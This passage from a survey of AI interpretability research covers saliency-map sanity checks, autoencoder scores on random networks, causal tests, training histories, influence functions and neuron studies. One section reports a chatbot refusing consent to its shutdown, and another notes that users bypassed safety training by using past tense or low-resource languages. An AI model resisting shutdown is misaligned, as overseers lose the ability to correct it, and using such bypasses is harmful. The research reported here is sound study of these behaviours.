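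His concern has since moved to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. In an interview with Fortune (2026), he worried that their behaviour might become harder to predict and interpret as they grow more autonomous. LawZero, the organisation he founded to develop safer AI, has a board to oversee how people use its work, because he thinks a safe method could still do harm if misused.

### Heat maps that survive the loss of the model

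An explanation can look convincing and have almost nothing to do with the model. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. Rudin shows that, for a photograph of a husky, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same, because both highlight the dog. Researchers who publish only the map for the correct label may not notice this.

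In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the network at all. They took Inception v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, from the top layers down, until nothing it had learned was left. After each step they drew new maps and compared them with the originals. A map that describes what the network learned should change a great deal.

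The simplest map, the gradient, shows how much a small change in each pixel would change the network's score for a label. Gradient maps and those from a method called GradCAM changed as they should. Guided backpropagation, which calculates the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the layers, produced almost the same picture throughout. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard tool that outlines objects in a picture without a trained model. The team cites an earlier mathematical analysis suggesting that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

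Methods that multiply the gradient by the image gave a mixed result. A row of five pixels with values (0, 0.9, 1, 0.8, 0), a bright stroke on a black background, illustrates why.

| Network | Gradient | Gradient × image |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | (2, −1, 3, 1, −2) | (0, −0.9, 3, 0.8, 0) |
| Random weights | (−1, 2, −2, 1, 3) | (0, 1.8, −2, 0.8, 0) |

Both products are zero where the image is black and large where it is bright, so a map that shows only their size will trace the stroke whatever the network has learned. Their signs do change with the network's weights. In the experiment, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the correlation between the old and new maps, with signs included, fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

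In another test, the team shuffled the labels on images of handwritten digits and clothes, and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. These networks could only guess the labels of new images. Several methods still produced maps that followed the shape of the digit, which a viewer could easily have taken for real explanations.

A method that fails these tests can't help debug a network, since its maps stay much the same when the network breaks. Passing is weaker evidence, because a method can depend on the weights, as the gradient does, without identifying the right reason for a decision. Adebayo and colleagues did not intend their results as a verdict on existing methods, and they note that even a random network has a structure that affects how it processes images. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods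 as passing fully. The result may also depend on the images, because two maps of a photograph with one obvious object tend to look alike. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a revised test that uses images with several objects or parts of objects, and guided backpropagation passes it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott cite the original result against saliency maps in general, although the gradient and GradCAM passed.

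### Good scores for a network that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to SAEs, which rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. For each size, they trained SAEs on the trained model and on versions with random weights. One version randomised every weight but kept the average and spread of each set of weights. Another kept the list of numbers the trained model starts with for each token and randomised the rest. They also used Pythia's weights from before training.

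As a control, they ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's starting list of numbers. The same word then had different numbers every time it appeared, so there should have been nothing for an SAE to find.

The team sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, read passages that activated each feature and wrote an explanation of the feature. It then used the explanation to judge whether the words marked in other passages were the ones that activated the feature. Guessing gives a score of 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

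For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models. The team got similar results when they trained the SAEs on ten times as much text for two of the models, and when they changed the number of SAE features for a third model.

The features help explain these scores. One feature in a network with random weights was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama wrongly described it as a feature for individuals or entities with authority over something, but the feature did respond consistently to "Stark". Even a random network gives each occurrence of "Stark" the same initial list of numbers, so a feature in its later layers can respond to the word.

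There is also a mathematical reason to expect features in a random network. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few arrows from a long list. We can write it as *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the arrows and *z* gives the strength of each one, mostly zero. If the layer multiplies this by random weights *W*, the result is

*W*(*Dz*) = (*WD*)*z*.

The random layer changes the features' directions but not their strengths, so an SAE can find the features after the layer as well as before it. In small experiments, random networks with a threshold seemed to make the pattern even sparser. Heap and colleagues do not know which effect matters more in Pythia.

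They did find a measure that separated the trained model from the random ones. For each feature, they calculated the share *p* of its total activation that fell on each token, and then the entropy of those shares, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. A feature active only on "Stark" has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over four tokens has an entropy of 2. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained model, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but tended to stay low in the random models. Only the trained model had features that were active on many tokens and that the explanations described well.

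The study therefore shows a weakness in the scores, but does not settle how much SAEs capture of what a trained model has learned. It covers one family of models and one collection of web text. Other researchers had found that scores did differ between trained and random single-layer models, and that on chess games SAEs extracted much more from trained models. But a high average score alone does not show that a company's features reflect anything the model learned. The company would also have to report the score for a random copy of the model.

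### Changing the activations to see what matters

Interpretability researchers answer these results with causal tests. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes the computation that produced an output. Looking at a picture or a score can't establish that an explanation is faithful, but researchers can change the part of the network named in the explanation and check whether the output changes as predicted. In ablation, they switch the part off by setting its activation to zero or to an average value. In activation patching, they replace its activation with one recorded on a different input.

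A small example shows why this is necessary. Suppose a bank's network computes the risk of a loan from the applicant's debt, *d*, and a number *g* that is 1 if the applicant lives in the baker's district and 0 otherwise. It has two neurons, and the risk score is their sum:

neuron 1 = *d* + *g*, neuron 2 = *d* − *g*, score = neuron 1 + neuron 2 = 2*d*.

Take the baker and an applicant from another district, each with a debt of 3.

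| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Other applicant | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Baker, neuron 1 off | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Other applicant, neuron 1 off | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A probe that takes half the difference between the two neurons reads 1 for the baker and 0 for the other applicant. It identifies the district correctly for every applicant, and both neurons vary with the district. Yet the district has no effect on the score, because the two neurons' contributions cancel. A regulator who relied on the probe would wrongly accuse the bank of using the district to score applicants.

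Ablation is misleading here too. With neuron 1 off, the baker's score differs from the other applicant's, so the district now seems to count. Setting neuron 1 to its average of 3.5 still gives different scores, 5.5 and 6.5. Both tests create a dependence on the district that the original network did not have.

The right test changes only the information about the district. Replacing the baker's activations (4, 2) with (3, 3) leaves the debt unchanged, and the score stays at 6. To interpret this result, the engineer also needs a comparison, or null. A change of the same size in a random direction would move the score by about 1.3 on average, so the test could have detected an effect.

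Researchers working on real models need comparisons of the same kind. Anthropic made one in its J-lens experiment by also swapping, at equal strength, the part of a concept that the lens could not read. Claude's answer seldom changed. The random networks used by Adebayo and by Heap provide another control. If a method finds an equally convincing mechanism in a network with no learned behaviour, that mechanism is probably an artifact of the method.

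Causal tests can also miss a part that matters, because networks often make up for its loss. Barez and colleagues include necessity and sufficiency among the basic ideas of causal inference. To test necessity, researchers remove a part and check whether the behaviour disappears. To test sufficiency, they keep only that part and check whether the behaviour survives, as Leo Gao's group at OpenAI does with its circuits. If two parts can each produce the behaviour alone, either one could pass the sufficiency test but fail the necessity test.

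These methods partly answer Rudin's objection. The claim that changing a direction changed the answer on particular prompts is about the model itself, not an imitation of it, and can be true even if it leaves out most of the computation. The methods do less to answer Hendrycks and Hiscott, because a test on a thousand prompts may not include the rare case in which the model works differently.

### Networks that people can read by design

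Rudin's alternative is hardest to apply to images and text, where researchers have tried several approaches. A concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced under that name in 2020, first predicts concepts that people have named and then uses only those to reach its result. For a knee x-ray, the concepts might include bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and a simple formula would turn them into an arthritis grade. A doctor who disagrees about the bone spurs can correct that value and see the new grade. Koh and colleagues reported accuracy close to that of ordinary networks on knee x-rays and bird photographs.

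The drawback is that experts have to choose the concepts and label thousands of images. If they leave out something important, the model must either do without it or encode it in the values of other concepts. Suppose the network gives "bone spurs" a value of 0.8 for images from one hospital and 0.9 for images from another. A doctor would read both as "probably yes", but a formula that multiplies the value by 10 and applies a threshold of 8.5 would give different results for the two hospitals. Rounding every concept to yes or no would prevent this, but it would also discard real uncertainty.

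ProtoPNet, an image classifier by Chaofan Chen, Rudin and others, compares parts of a new image with parts of training images, so it doesn't need a fixed list of concepts. *How transparency changed over time*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives it as an example of a network that reasons about images much as a person would. The same post warns that methods that rely on expert-designed features for each subject tend to lose to general methods with more computing power. Concept bottlenecks have the same weakness, although researchers have since built versions for language models.

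Weight-sparse transformers, which Gao's group at OpenAI described in November 2025, need no list of concepts. During training, a program repeatedly set all but the largest weights to zero, which left the model sparsely connected. The team then removed every part that a task didn't need and examined what was left. One task was to close quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The resulting circuit had one neuron that detected quotation marks, another that told the two kinds apart, and an attention head that carried the information to the end of the text.

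The trade-off between interpretability and accuracy that Rudin calls a myth is clear here. For a model of a given size, fewer connections made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger models improved the balance, but the team had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The larger Olmo 3 model, by comparison, has 32 billion parameters. The team estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so no company would willingly use one for a commercial chatbot.

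Barez and colleagues now cover related methods, including training that limits the number of active features or the connections attention makes between tokens. None of these methods has yet produced an interpretable model that can compete with the leading chatbots.

Gao's group has also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. It trains a sparse model together with links that translate between its activations and those of an existing model, so that a change in one model should produce a matching change in the other. The early results were promising. But the sparse model imitates the existing one, so Rudin's objection applies wherever the two differ.

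## The view that a model is best explained by its training

Probes, circuit tracing and causal tests all begin with a finished network. Naomi Saphra, a computer scientist at Boston University, thinks that researchers who look only at the finished network will often misread what they find. Training builds a network through an enormous number of small adjustments, and she argues that understanding a part of the network requires knowing when it formed and what it developed from. She made this argument in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), a title that likens the usual focus on finished networks to explaining animals without evolution. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she adapted a biologist's famous remark: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent." Stochastic gradient descent is the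 standard training procedure.

### Leftovers in a finished network

Saphra thinks interpretability researchers risk inventing functions for parts of a model that have none, just as an anatomist who assumed that every bone had a job might invent one for the tailbone, a remnant of a tail. A language model goes through very different stages during training. At first its predictions mostly reflect how common each word is, then which pairs of words are common, then which triples, and it learns more complex grammar later. A part that served an early stage may still be there at the end, when the model no longer uses it. Other parts may be side effects that never had a use.

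Her main example comes from image classification, where some neurons respond strongly to only one kind of image, such as cats. In 2021 Leavitt and Morcos found that a network performs better when researchers prevent these selective neurons from forming during training, even though the neurons might seem necessary for recognising cats. A finished network could still depend on its selective neurons, even if it would have performed better had they never formed. The claim that the neurons are leftovers rests on later work by Ranadive and colleagues, who traced them to an early stage of training.

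Switching off a neuron in the finished network may not show what that neuron does. Suppose a model gets worse at French without a certain neuron. Saphra told Quanta that the neuron may simply interact strongly with the rest of the network, so that removing it harms many abilities, including French. Removing it also puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, where it may behave erratically. The bank's toy network had a similar problem when switching off one neuron made it depend on the applicant's district, which the original network did not.

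Training history can also help check whether a structure is responsible for an ability, because the two should appear together if it is. In 2024, Chen and colleagues saw this in a masked language model, which learns by filling in missing words. Attention heads began to link grammatically related words, and shortly afterwards the model improved sharply on difficult points of grammar. When the researchers suppressed the attention pattern during training, the improvement came later.

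Saphra nearly made the mistake she warns about. Her co-authors had trained a text classifier many times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. The resulting models fell into groups that handled unfamiliar inputs differently, and the team suspected that some had become stuck in a worse solution. But the models in the worse group might only have been learning more slowly and still moving toward the better one. The team could not tell which from the final models alone, so it examined checkpoints, versions of a model saved during training. As training continued, the models most typical of each group settled further into it, which supported the team's suspicion, although some others did move to the better group.

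She accepts that some questions can be answered without a history. People knew what eyes were for long before Darwin, and researchers can tell from a finished model that a neuron responds to a certain property. She also accepts that a claim about causes needs an experiment, since two things can appear together by chance. She proposes only that anyone who analyses a trained model repeat the analysis on several earlier checkpoints.

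### How induction heads appear

The best-studied structure of this kind is the induction head, an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later another "Aunt", an induction head finds the word that followed the first "Aunt" and makes the model more likely to predict it next. Anthropic's attribution graph for a passage about Aunt Sally left out this step.

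The circuit needs two heads in different layers. At "Sally", the earlier head adds information about the preceding word, "Aunt", to the residual stream. At the second "Aunt", the induction head uses this information to attend to "Sally" and copies it as the next word. Because the circuit depends on the repetition and not on the particular words, it can also complete a name that was not in the training data.

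In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues followed these heads through training. To measure in-context learning, a model's ability to learn from the text in front of it, they took its average error in predicting the 500th token of a text and subtracted its average error on the 50th. A model with an error of 2.8 on the 500th token and 3.2 on the 50th scores −0.4, and a model that gains nothing from the longer text scores about 0. According to Barez and colleagues, this score changed abruptly after the models had trained on roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and induction heads formed in the same period. The overall training error showed only a small bump. If Olmo 3 went through the same change at the same point, it would happen within the first thousandth of its pretraining, so a researcher with only a few widely spaced checkpoints would miss it.

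Timing alone is weak evidence, because other things happen in the same period. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that attention at each position could also draw on the token before it, which let a single layer form the circuit that had previously taken two. One-layer models then developed in-context learning that they otherwise never acquire, and in deeper models the change came earlier. This is strong evidence of a causal link, but it is not conclusive, because direct access to the preceding token may have helped the models in other ways too.

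Singh and colleagues found in 2024, in small controlled settings, that many heads acquire the copying behaviour gradually and that the sudden jump comes from their combined effect. Yin and Steinhardt reported in 2025 that some induction heads later turn into heads that represent a whole task, such as translating into French, and that these heads come to account for most of a model's ability to learn from a few examples in a prompt. Someone who studied the model only up to 5 billion tokens would therefore describe the finished model wrongly. Tigges and colleagues showed in 2024 that the heads and neurons that carry out an algorithm can change during training even when the algorithm stays the same, so an explanation that names a particular neuron may hold for one checkpoint but not the next.

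### The complaint about fixing it in post

Saphra and others want to use the history of training to prevent faults as well as to explain them. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accuse AI developers of a habit of "fix it in post", a phrase from film-making. When a trained model does something unwanted, developers train it further until the behaviour stops, without asking why it developed. One of the paper's examples is DALL-E 2, an image generator that produced mostly white men when users asked for a "CEO". OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests, which made the pictures more varied without changing the model.

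Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI, Saphra and their co-authors write that a real science of training would let researchers predict a property of a model before training ends, and notice and correct training that is going wrong. Eventually, researchers could choose a property in advance and design a procedure that reliably produces it. So far, they can predict a model's average prediction error quite well from its size and the amount of computation used to train it. Even this may involve little understanding, because a curve fitted to past training runs can forecast the error well without explaining it.

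Developers can reply that they must reduce harm now and can't wait for a theory. Biderman and colleagues accept the need for quick repairs but point out how easily they fail. Users have got around safety training by putting a request in the past tense or in a language with little training data, and further training on harmless examples can weaken it. These failures show that the repairs are shallow, but not that a better theory would have produced deeper ones. Barez and colleagues add that the complaint shouldn't be taken as a rejection of post-training, since post-training is also a training process, and some faults, such as flattery of the user, mainly begin there.

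Another objection is that training is too complicated to explain anything. Simon and colleagues, who want a mathematical theory of training, reply that it is complex but not opaque. The data, the objective and the rule for changing the weights are all explicit, and researchers can record every step. But this complexity means that an explanation from training may be no shorter than one from the weights, since trillions of tokens and a long series of updates are at least as hard to survey as a finished network.

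The same training recipe can also produce different mechanisms. In work Saphra described to Quanta, she and her colleagues used this variation to study how models work. They compared models trained from many random starting points and looked for internal structures that correlated with a particular way of handling new inputs. If the two still correlate when everything else is the same, they are probably connected. But because two runs on the same data can end with different circuits, an auditor can't tell from the recipe alone which circuit a model has, and has to look inside it.

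### Estimating the effect of one example

A study of checkpoints can show when a structure formed, but not which texts produced it. Training data attribution traces a model's behaviour to particular training examples. The baker whom the bank refused, for instance, might want to know which past loans led the network to penalise applicants from the district.

The direct way to find out is to delete a loan from the records, train the network again and compare the results. For a large model this is hopeless. A single training run can cost millions of dollars, and the test needs a new run for every example. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang brought from statistics to deep learning in 2017, estimate the effect without retraining. For an example *z* among *N* training examples, the estimated effect of removing it is

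change in weights ≈ (1/*N*) × *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

Here *L*(*z*) is the model's error on the example. Its gradient, ∇*L*(*z*), measures how much that error would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. The Hessian, *H*, is a table of curvatures that describes how the gradient of the average error changes as the weights move, and *H*⁻¹ is its inverse. At the end of ideal training, the pulls of all the examples on the weights cancel out. If one example is removed, the others together pull the weights in the direction opposite to its pull. The weights move only a short way before settling again if the average error curves steeply, but a long way if it is nearly flat.

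The simplest case is a model with one weight, *θ*, that training fits to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6. Let the error on a number *z* be ½(*θ* − *z*)². The average error is lowest when *θ* is the mean, 3. The gradient for the number 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, and the curvature is 1, because moving *θ* by 1 changes the gradient by 1. The formula predicts that removing 6 will change the weight by

¼ × (−3) = −0.75.

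The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true change is −1.

The gap arises because the formula uses the curvature of the original error, to which all four numbers contribute. Removing 6 also removes a quarter of that curvature, and dividing −0.75 by the remaining 0.75 gives the correct change of −1. With a thousand numbers, the same gap would be only 0.1% of the true change.

Researchers usually care more about an output than about the weights. To estimate the effect on a quantity *f*, they multiply by its gradient:

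change in *f* ≈ (1/*N*) × ∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

Suppose *f* is the model's error on a new number, 4. Its gradient is 3 − 4 = −1, so the formula predicts that removing 6 will raise the error by 0.75. The error actually rises by 1.5, from 0.5 to 2, which is twice the predicted increase. But the formula gets the direction right and correctly ranks the four training numbers by their effect on the error. A correct ranking may be enough to find the most influential examples in a large collection.

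### Why networks are harder

A neural network violates most of the assumptions that make the method work for a mean. Its error is not a simple bowl with one lowest point. Suppose a loan program receives the applicant's income twice, in two identical columns. Raising one column's weight and lowering the other's by the same amount changes no output, so the curvature in that direction is zero and the formula would divide by zero. Large networks have many directions in which the error is flat or nearly flat. In others the error curves downwards, and the formula can give the wrong sign. Developers also stop training before the error reaches its minimum, so the pulls of the examples have not cancelled out.

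The usual remedy is to replace the Hessian with an approximation that has no negative curvature and to add a small number to the curvature in every direction. This makes the calculation possible but changes what the result describes. Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that it describes a small adjustment to the existing model that changes its fit to an example while keeping its weights and other outputs close to what they were. It does not describe a model trained from scratch without the example.

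The table is also very large. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its table of curvatures has 16 trillion entries. An approximation called K-FAC treats each layer separately and builds its table from two much smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. In this example, the smaller tables have 17 million entries in total. This approach requires assuming that the inputs and the gradients vary independently.

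Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to use the method on large language models. They used a more accurate version of K-FAC, published by George and colleagues in 2018, on models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest network in earlier work had 300 million. In one test, someone told a chatbot that they needed to shut it down and asked for its consent. The chatbot refused and said it enjoyed living and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential training passages had little to do with this exchange. They shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer, and one was about the appointment of bishops after the American Revolution. For the largest model, the most influential passage was a scene from a science-fiction novel in which a spaceship's computer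 called Hal seems lonely and asks its crew to stay. Another influential passage described a man close to death in a desert.

Grosse and colleagues concluded that such answers come from imitating similar behaviour in the training text rather than from sophisticated planning. The Hal passage makes this plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The chatbot had gone through post-training, but the calculation covered only its pretrained version. The team searched only a fraction of the training text and considered only the weights of the neuron layers, leaving out attention. They also did not train a model without the science fiction to see whether the answer changed.

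Influence was spread over many passages, which suggests that the models' typical answers were not copies of a few texts. Larger models drew on passages that were related in meaning, sometimes in another language. Surprisingly, a passage had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before the phrases related to the answer. Grosse and colleagues warned that their calculation would probably miss large reorganisations of a network, such as the formation of a complex circuit, so it is a poor tool for finding out which texts gave rise to induction heads.

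### Are the influential examples the right ones?

Researchers have since tested whether influence functions rank documents highly when they state a fact the model knows, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. In 2025 Ruis and colleagues found such documents among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases, using models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The same year, Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar, a newer method, was worse at retrieving them than BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. These tests may be unfair, since the documents that state a fact are not necessarily the ones the model learned it from. Keyword search also has an advantage when the task is to find documents that contain certain words.

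Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) designed a better test in *Under the Influence*. They chose a property, such as the grammatical rule that makes "The boy hurt himself" correct and "The boy hurt herself" wrong, and removed every sentence in which their filter found the construction. They trained one model on the full text and another on the filtered text. If only the first model preferred the correct sentence, the removed sentences had evidently helped it learn the rule, and a good attribution method should find them. The team tested four grammatical patterns and a range of facts on small models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

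The sentences that the methods ranked as influential were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the property in question. How often they did, and how the others were relevant, depended on the property, the size of the model and the method. Some sentences without the property may still have affected the model. In earlier work, Misra and Mahowald removed phrases like "a beautiful five days" from the training text, and their models still learned the construction from related ones. An auditor can therefore treat influential examples as leads, but shouldn't assume that each one contains the cause.

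The question is also less clear than the formula suggests. Because training involves random choices, a model may change more from one run to the next than from removing a single example. And if 200 defaults in the baker's district lowered its score, removing any one of them may make almost no difference, even though the group was decisive. Biderman and colleagues point to another ambiguity, which arises because text used late in training tends to affect a model more. One method may estimate what an example would contribute if developers shuffled the data and trained again, while another estimates what it contributed in the actual run. The answers can differ, and researchers often confuse them in papers.

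The amount of computation required is also still a problem. A thorough search needs a gradient for every candidate example, and K-FAC and TrackStar each need an additional pass over training data to estimate the curvature. Sindlinger and colleagues scored a sample of about 5 million sentences because scoring everything would have taken too much computation, even for their small models. TracIn, a method that needs less computation, avoids the Hessian. At several checkpoints, it measures whether a training step on one example would also have reduced the error on the output of interest, then adds up the results. It requires saved checkpoints and can miss what happened between them.

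### Finding the same words in the training text

OLMoTrace, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2025, finds the parts of a model's output that appear word for word in its training text. It can search trillions of tokens because they are indexed beforehand. The index lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted list is a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana. This puts all the places where "an" occurs next to each other. OLMoTrace can then find a phrase by repeatedly halving the part of the list it has to search, which takes about 42 steps for a text of 4 trillion tokens.

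For each word in a model's output, OLMoTrace looks for the longest run of text that starts there and also appears in the training data. It drops runs that break off in the middle of a word, continue past the end of a sentence, or lie inside a longer match. In a short biography of the singer Celine Dion, one match was "performing at a young age and gained". A user can then read the training documents that contain the match.

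This example also shows why a match between a model's output and a training document doesn't prove that the document caused the output. Many biographies of singers presumably contain a similar phrase, and the model could have written it without being trained on any particular one of them. If a sentence occurs in a thousand documents, removing the one on the user's screen from the training data would probably not change the output. A match with a long and unusual passage is much better evidence that the model learned it from the training text, though the model may still have assembled the words from common patterns. Biderman and colleagues cite research in which passages that models seemed to have memorised after one exposure were often standard wording with a few details filled in.

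OLMoTrace also misses training text that influences an output without sharing its words. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that translated an English paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese. Influence functions identified other passages with Chinese translations, including one about a singer's career. Those passages may have helped the model learn to translate, but a search for matching words would not connect them with the frisbee paragraph.

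### What fully open models make possible

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train probes on it, switch off its neurons and trace its circuits. But the weights contain no references to the texts that shaped them. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, conclude that researchers can connect a model's knowledge to its sources only if the developer discloses both the model and its training data. Fully open models come with their training data, code and checkpoints, which allow several kinds of research that weights alone do not.

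| What a researcher wants to do | Needs the weights | Needs the training text | Needs checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off a neuron in the finished model | Yes | No | No |
| Search for word-for-word matches | No | Yes | No |
| Calculate influence functions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Add up an example's influence during training | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Find out when a circuit formed | Yes | No | Yes |
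| Repeat part of the training with one change | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Pythia, the family of models that Biderman and others released in 2023, was built for such work. Its developers trained the models on a public collection of text called the Pile and published the intermediate versions. They used these to test their prediction that a model would be more likely to memorise text that appeared later in training. They found no effect of order, but other researchers later found one with better methods. The test depends on knowing when each text appeared in training, so a model's weights alone would not have been enough.

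The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI extend this openness to post-training. With Olmo 3, a researcher who finds an odd behaviour in the finished assistant can check whether it was in the base model or appeared after fine-tuning, preference tuning or reinforcement learning. Some newer models serve a narrower purpose. The Hubble models, for instance, have helped confirm that a text usually has to appear many times in the training data before a model can repeat it exactly.

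With checkpoints and data, researchers can also rerun parts of a model's training. In 2020, Frankle and colleagues restarted the training of networks from various points, each time with different random choices. Copies that separated early could reach quite different solutions, while copies that separated later reached closely related ones. In 2019, Achille and colleagues found that poor-quality data early in training did permanent damage, but the same data later did not. A list of a model's training data is therefore an incomplete history unless it also gives the order.

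Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely let outsiders see the intermediate versions of their models, and that outsiders even more rarely get more than one training run of a large model. Repeated runs are scarce even for fully open models, because each one costs as much as the original. Van der Wal and colleagues compared repeated runs in 2025 and found that abilities generally appeared at similar stages of training, but a few runs differed substantially from the rest.

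## Do single neurons have single meanings?

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and similar tools largely because they came to believe that single neurons are hard to read. Many neurons respond to things that look unrelated, and the usual explanation is superposition, the overlapping storage of features. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long essay against this belief. He had helped spread the belief by co-writing *Zoom In* in 2020 and by starting OpenAI's project to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL. The essay argues that the field misread its main evidence and that researchers can study most neurons directly, without first training a second network to untangle them. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers could trace circuits through a model's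 own neurons, and the results would describe the model itself rather than a second network's approximation of it.

### Cat faces, car fronts and the letter V

The best-known example of a mixed neuron is unit 4e:55 of the image classifier InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues reported in 2020 that it responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In a passage quoted in *I Can See Everything*, a 2026 post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Cammarata describes going back to a grid of images he had seen hundreds of times and thinking for a few seconds about what single thing they might all show. He decided that it was a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle.

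Almost any two things have something in common. "Cats" and "cars" both begin with C, but nobody would take that as the neuron's meaning. The V is more convincing because it also fits images outside the original description and excludes others. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* says the neuron responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

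Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics, the new version says that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V is the feature they share. This is a weaker claim, because a pure V detector would respond just as strongly to a V drawn on a blank page, while the neuron in the revised description could respond more strongly to a V that belongs to a cat. Olah's team tested its curve detectors with artificial drawings of curves, and the same kind of test would show how much of this neuron's response depends on the V alone.

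He also reinterprets the circuit that first suggested superposition, in which InceptionV1's car feature spreads over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. In 2020 he and Olah thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit like it. If he is right about the later neurons, this is better evidence for his view than the V, because a network gains nothing by storing information it never retrieves. But many weak connections could together recover the car feature, and a search for a single neuron that clearly reads the combination would miss them.

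His third piece of evidence comes from retraining the network. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were interpretable. Cammarata kept the size and training data the same but added later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, and he now finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that neurons in the small versions covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one had separate neurons for particular kinds. This counts against the idea that networks mix unrelated things when they run short of neurons, because the small versions should then have had the most mixed neurons.

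### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is recursive generalisation, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and adds related ones as training continues. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It later came to detect "diy", which contains them, and then "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but does not contain "iy". Someone who examined only the finished neuron, and happened to see passages with "iy" and "do it yourself", would probably call the mixture arbitrary.

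The two accounts differ on why one neuron responds to several things. Under superposition, the things share a neuron because they seldom occur together and so seldom interfere, and many other pairings would have worked just as well. Under recursive generalisation, they share it because they are similar in some way that matters to the network's task, so the pairing is informative.

Some neurons also seem to have several meanings until researchers look more carefully. Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata on a neuron in a leading language model that responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded strings in web addresses. When decoded, the strings contained "pr" words.

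However, a long enough chain of related meanings can connect almost anything, even if each step is reasonable and the two ends have nothing in common. An auditor who labelled the neuron "iy" would wrongly predict that it ignores "do it yourself". Cammarata recommends treating a neuron with two or three such meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. That makes sense for studying how neurons develop, but anyone who wants to predict the neuron's behaviour needs to know every group.

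### Counting neurons with one main job

Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, with the help of modern AI tools, examined a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% had just one main meaning. A different sample would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error of a share *p* in a sample of *n* is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.7 × 0.3/500) ≈ 0.0205,

and 95% of samples fall within about 1.96 standard errors of the true share, here 4 percentage points. The sample therefore suggests that between 66% and 74% of the model's 307,200 neurons, or roughly 203,000 to 227,000, would pass the same judgement.

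The other audit covered Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It counted each neuron's positive and negative directions, called neuron poles, separately because the gated neurons in newer models can be strongly active in both. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

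If each pole of a neuron has a 90% chance of having one main job, and the two poles are independent, then 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole. Many of these neurons may still do two unrelated things, because the jobs at the two poles can differ. GPT-2 XL has older, ungated neurons whose activations hardly go below zero, so the 70% and 90% figures do not measure the same thing.

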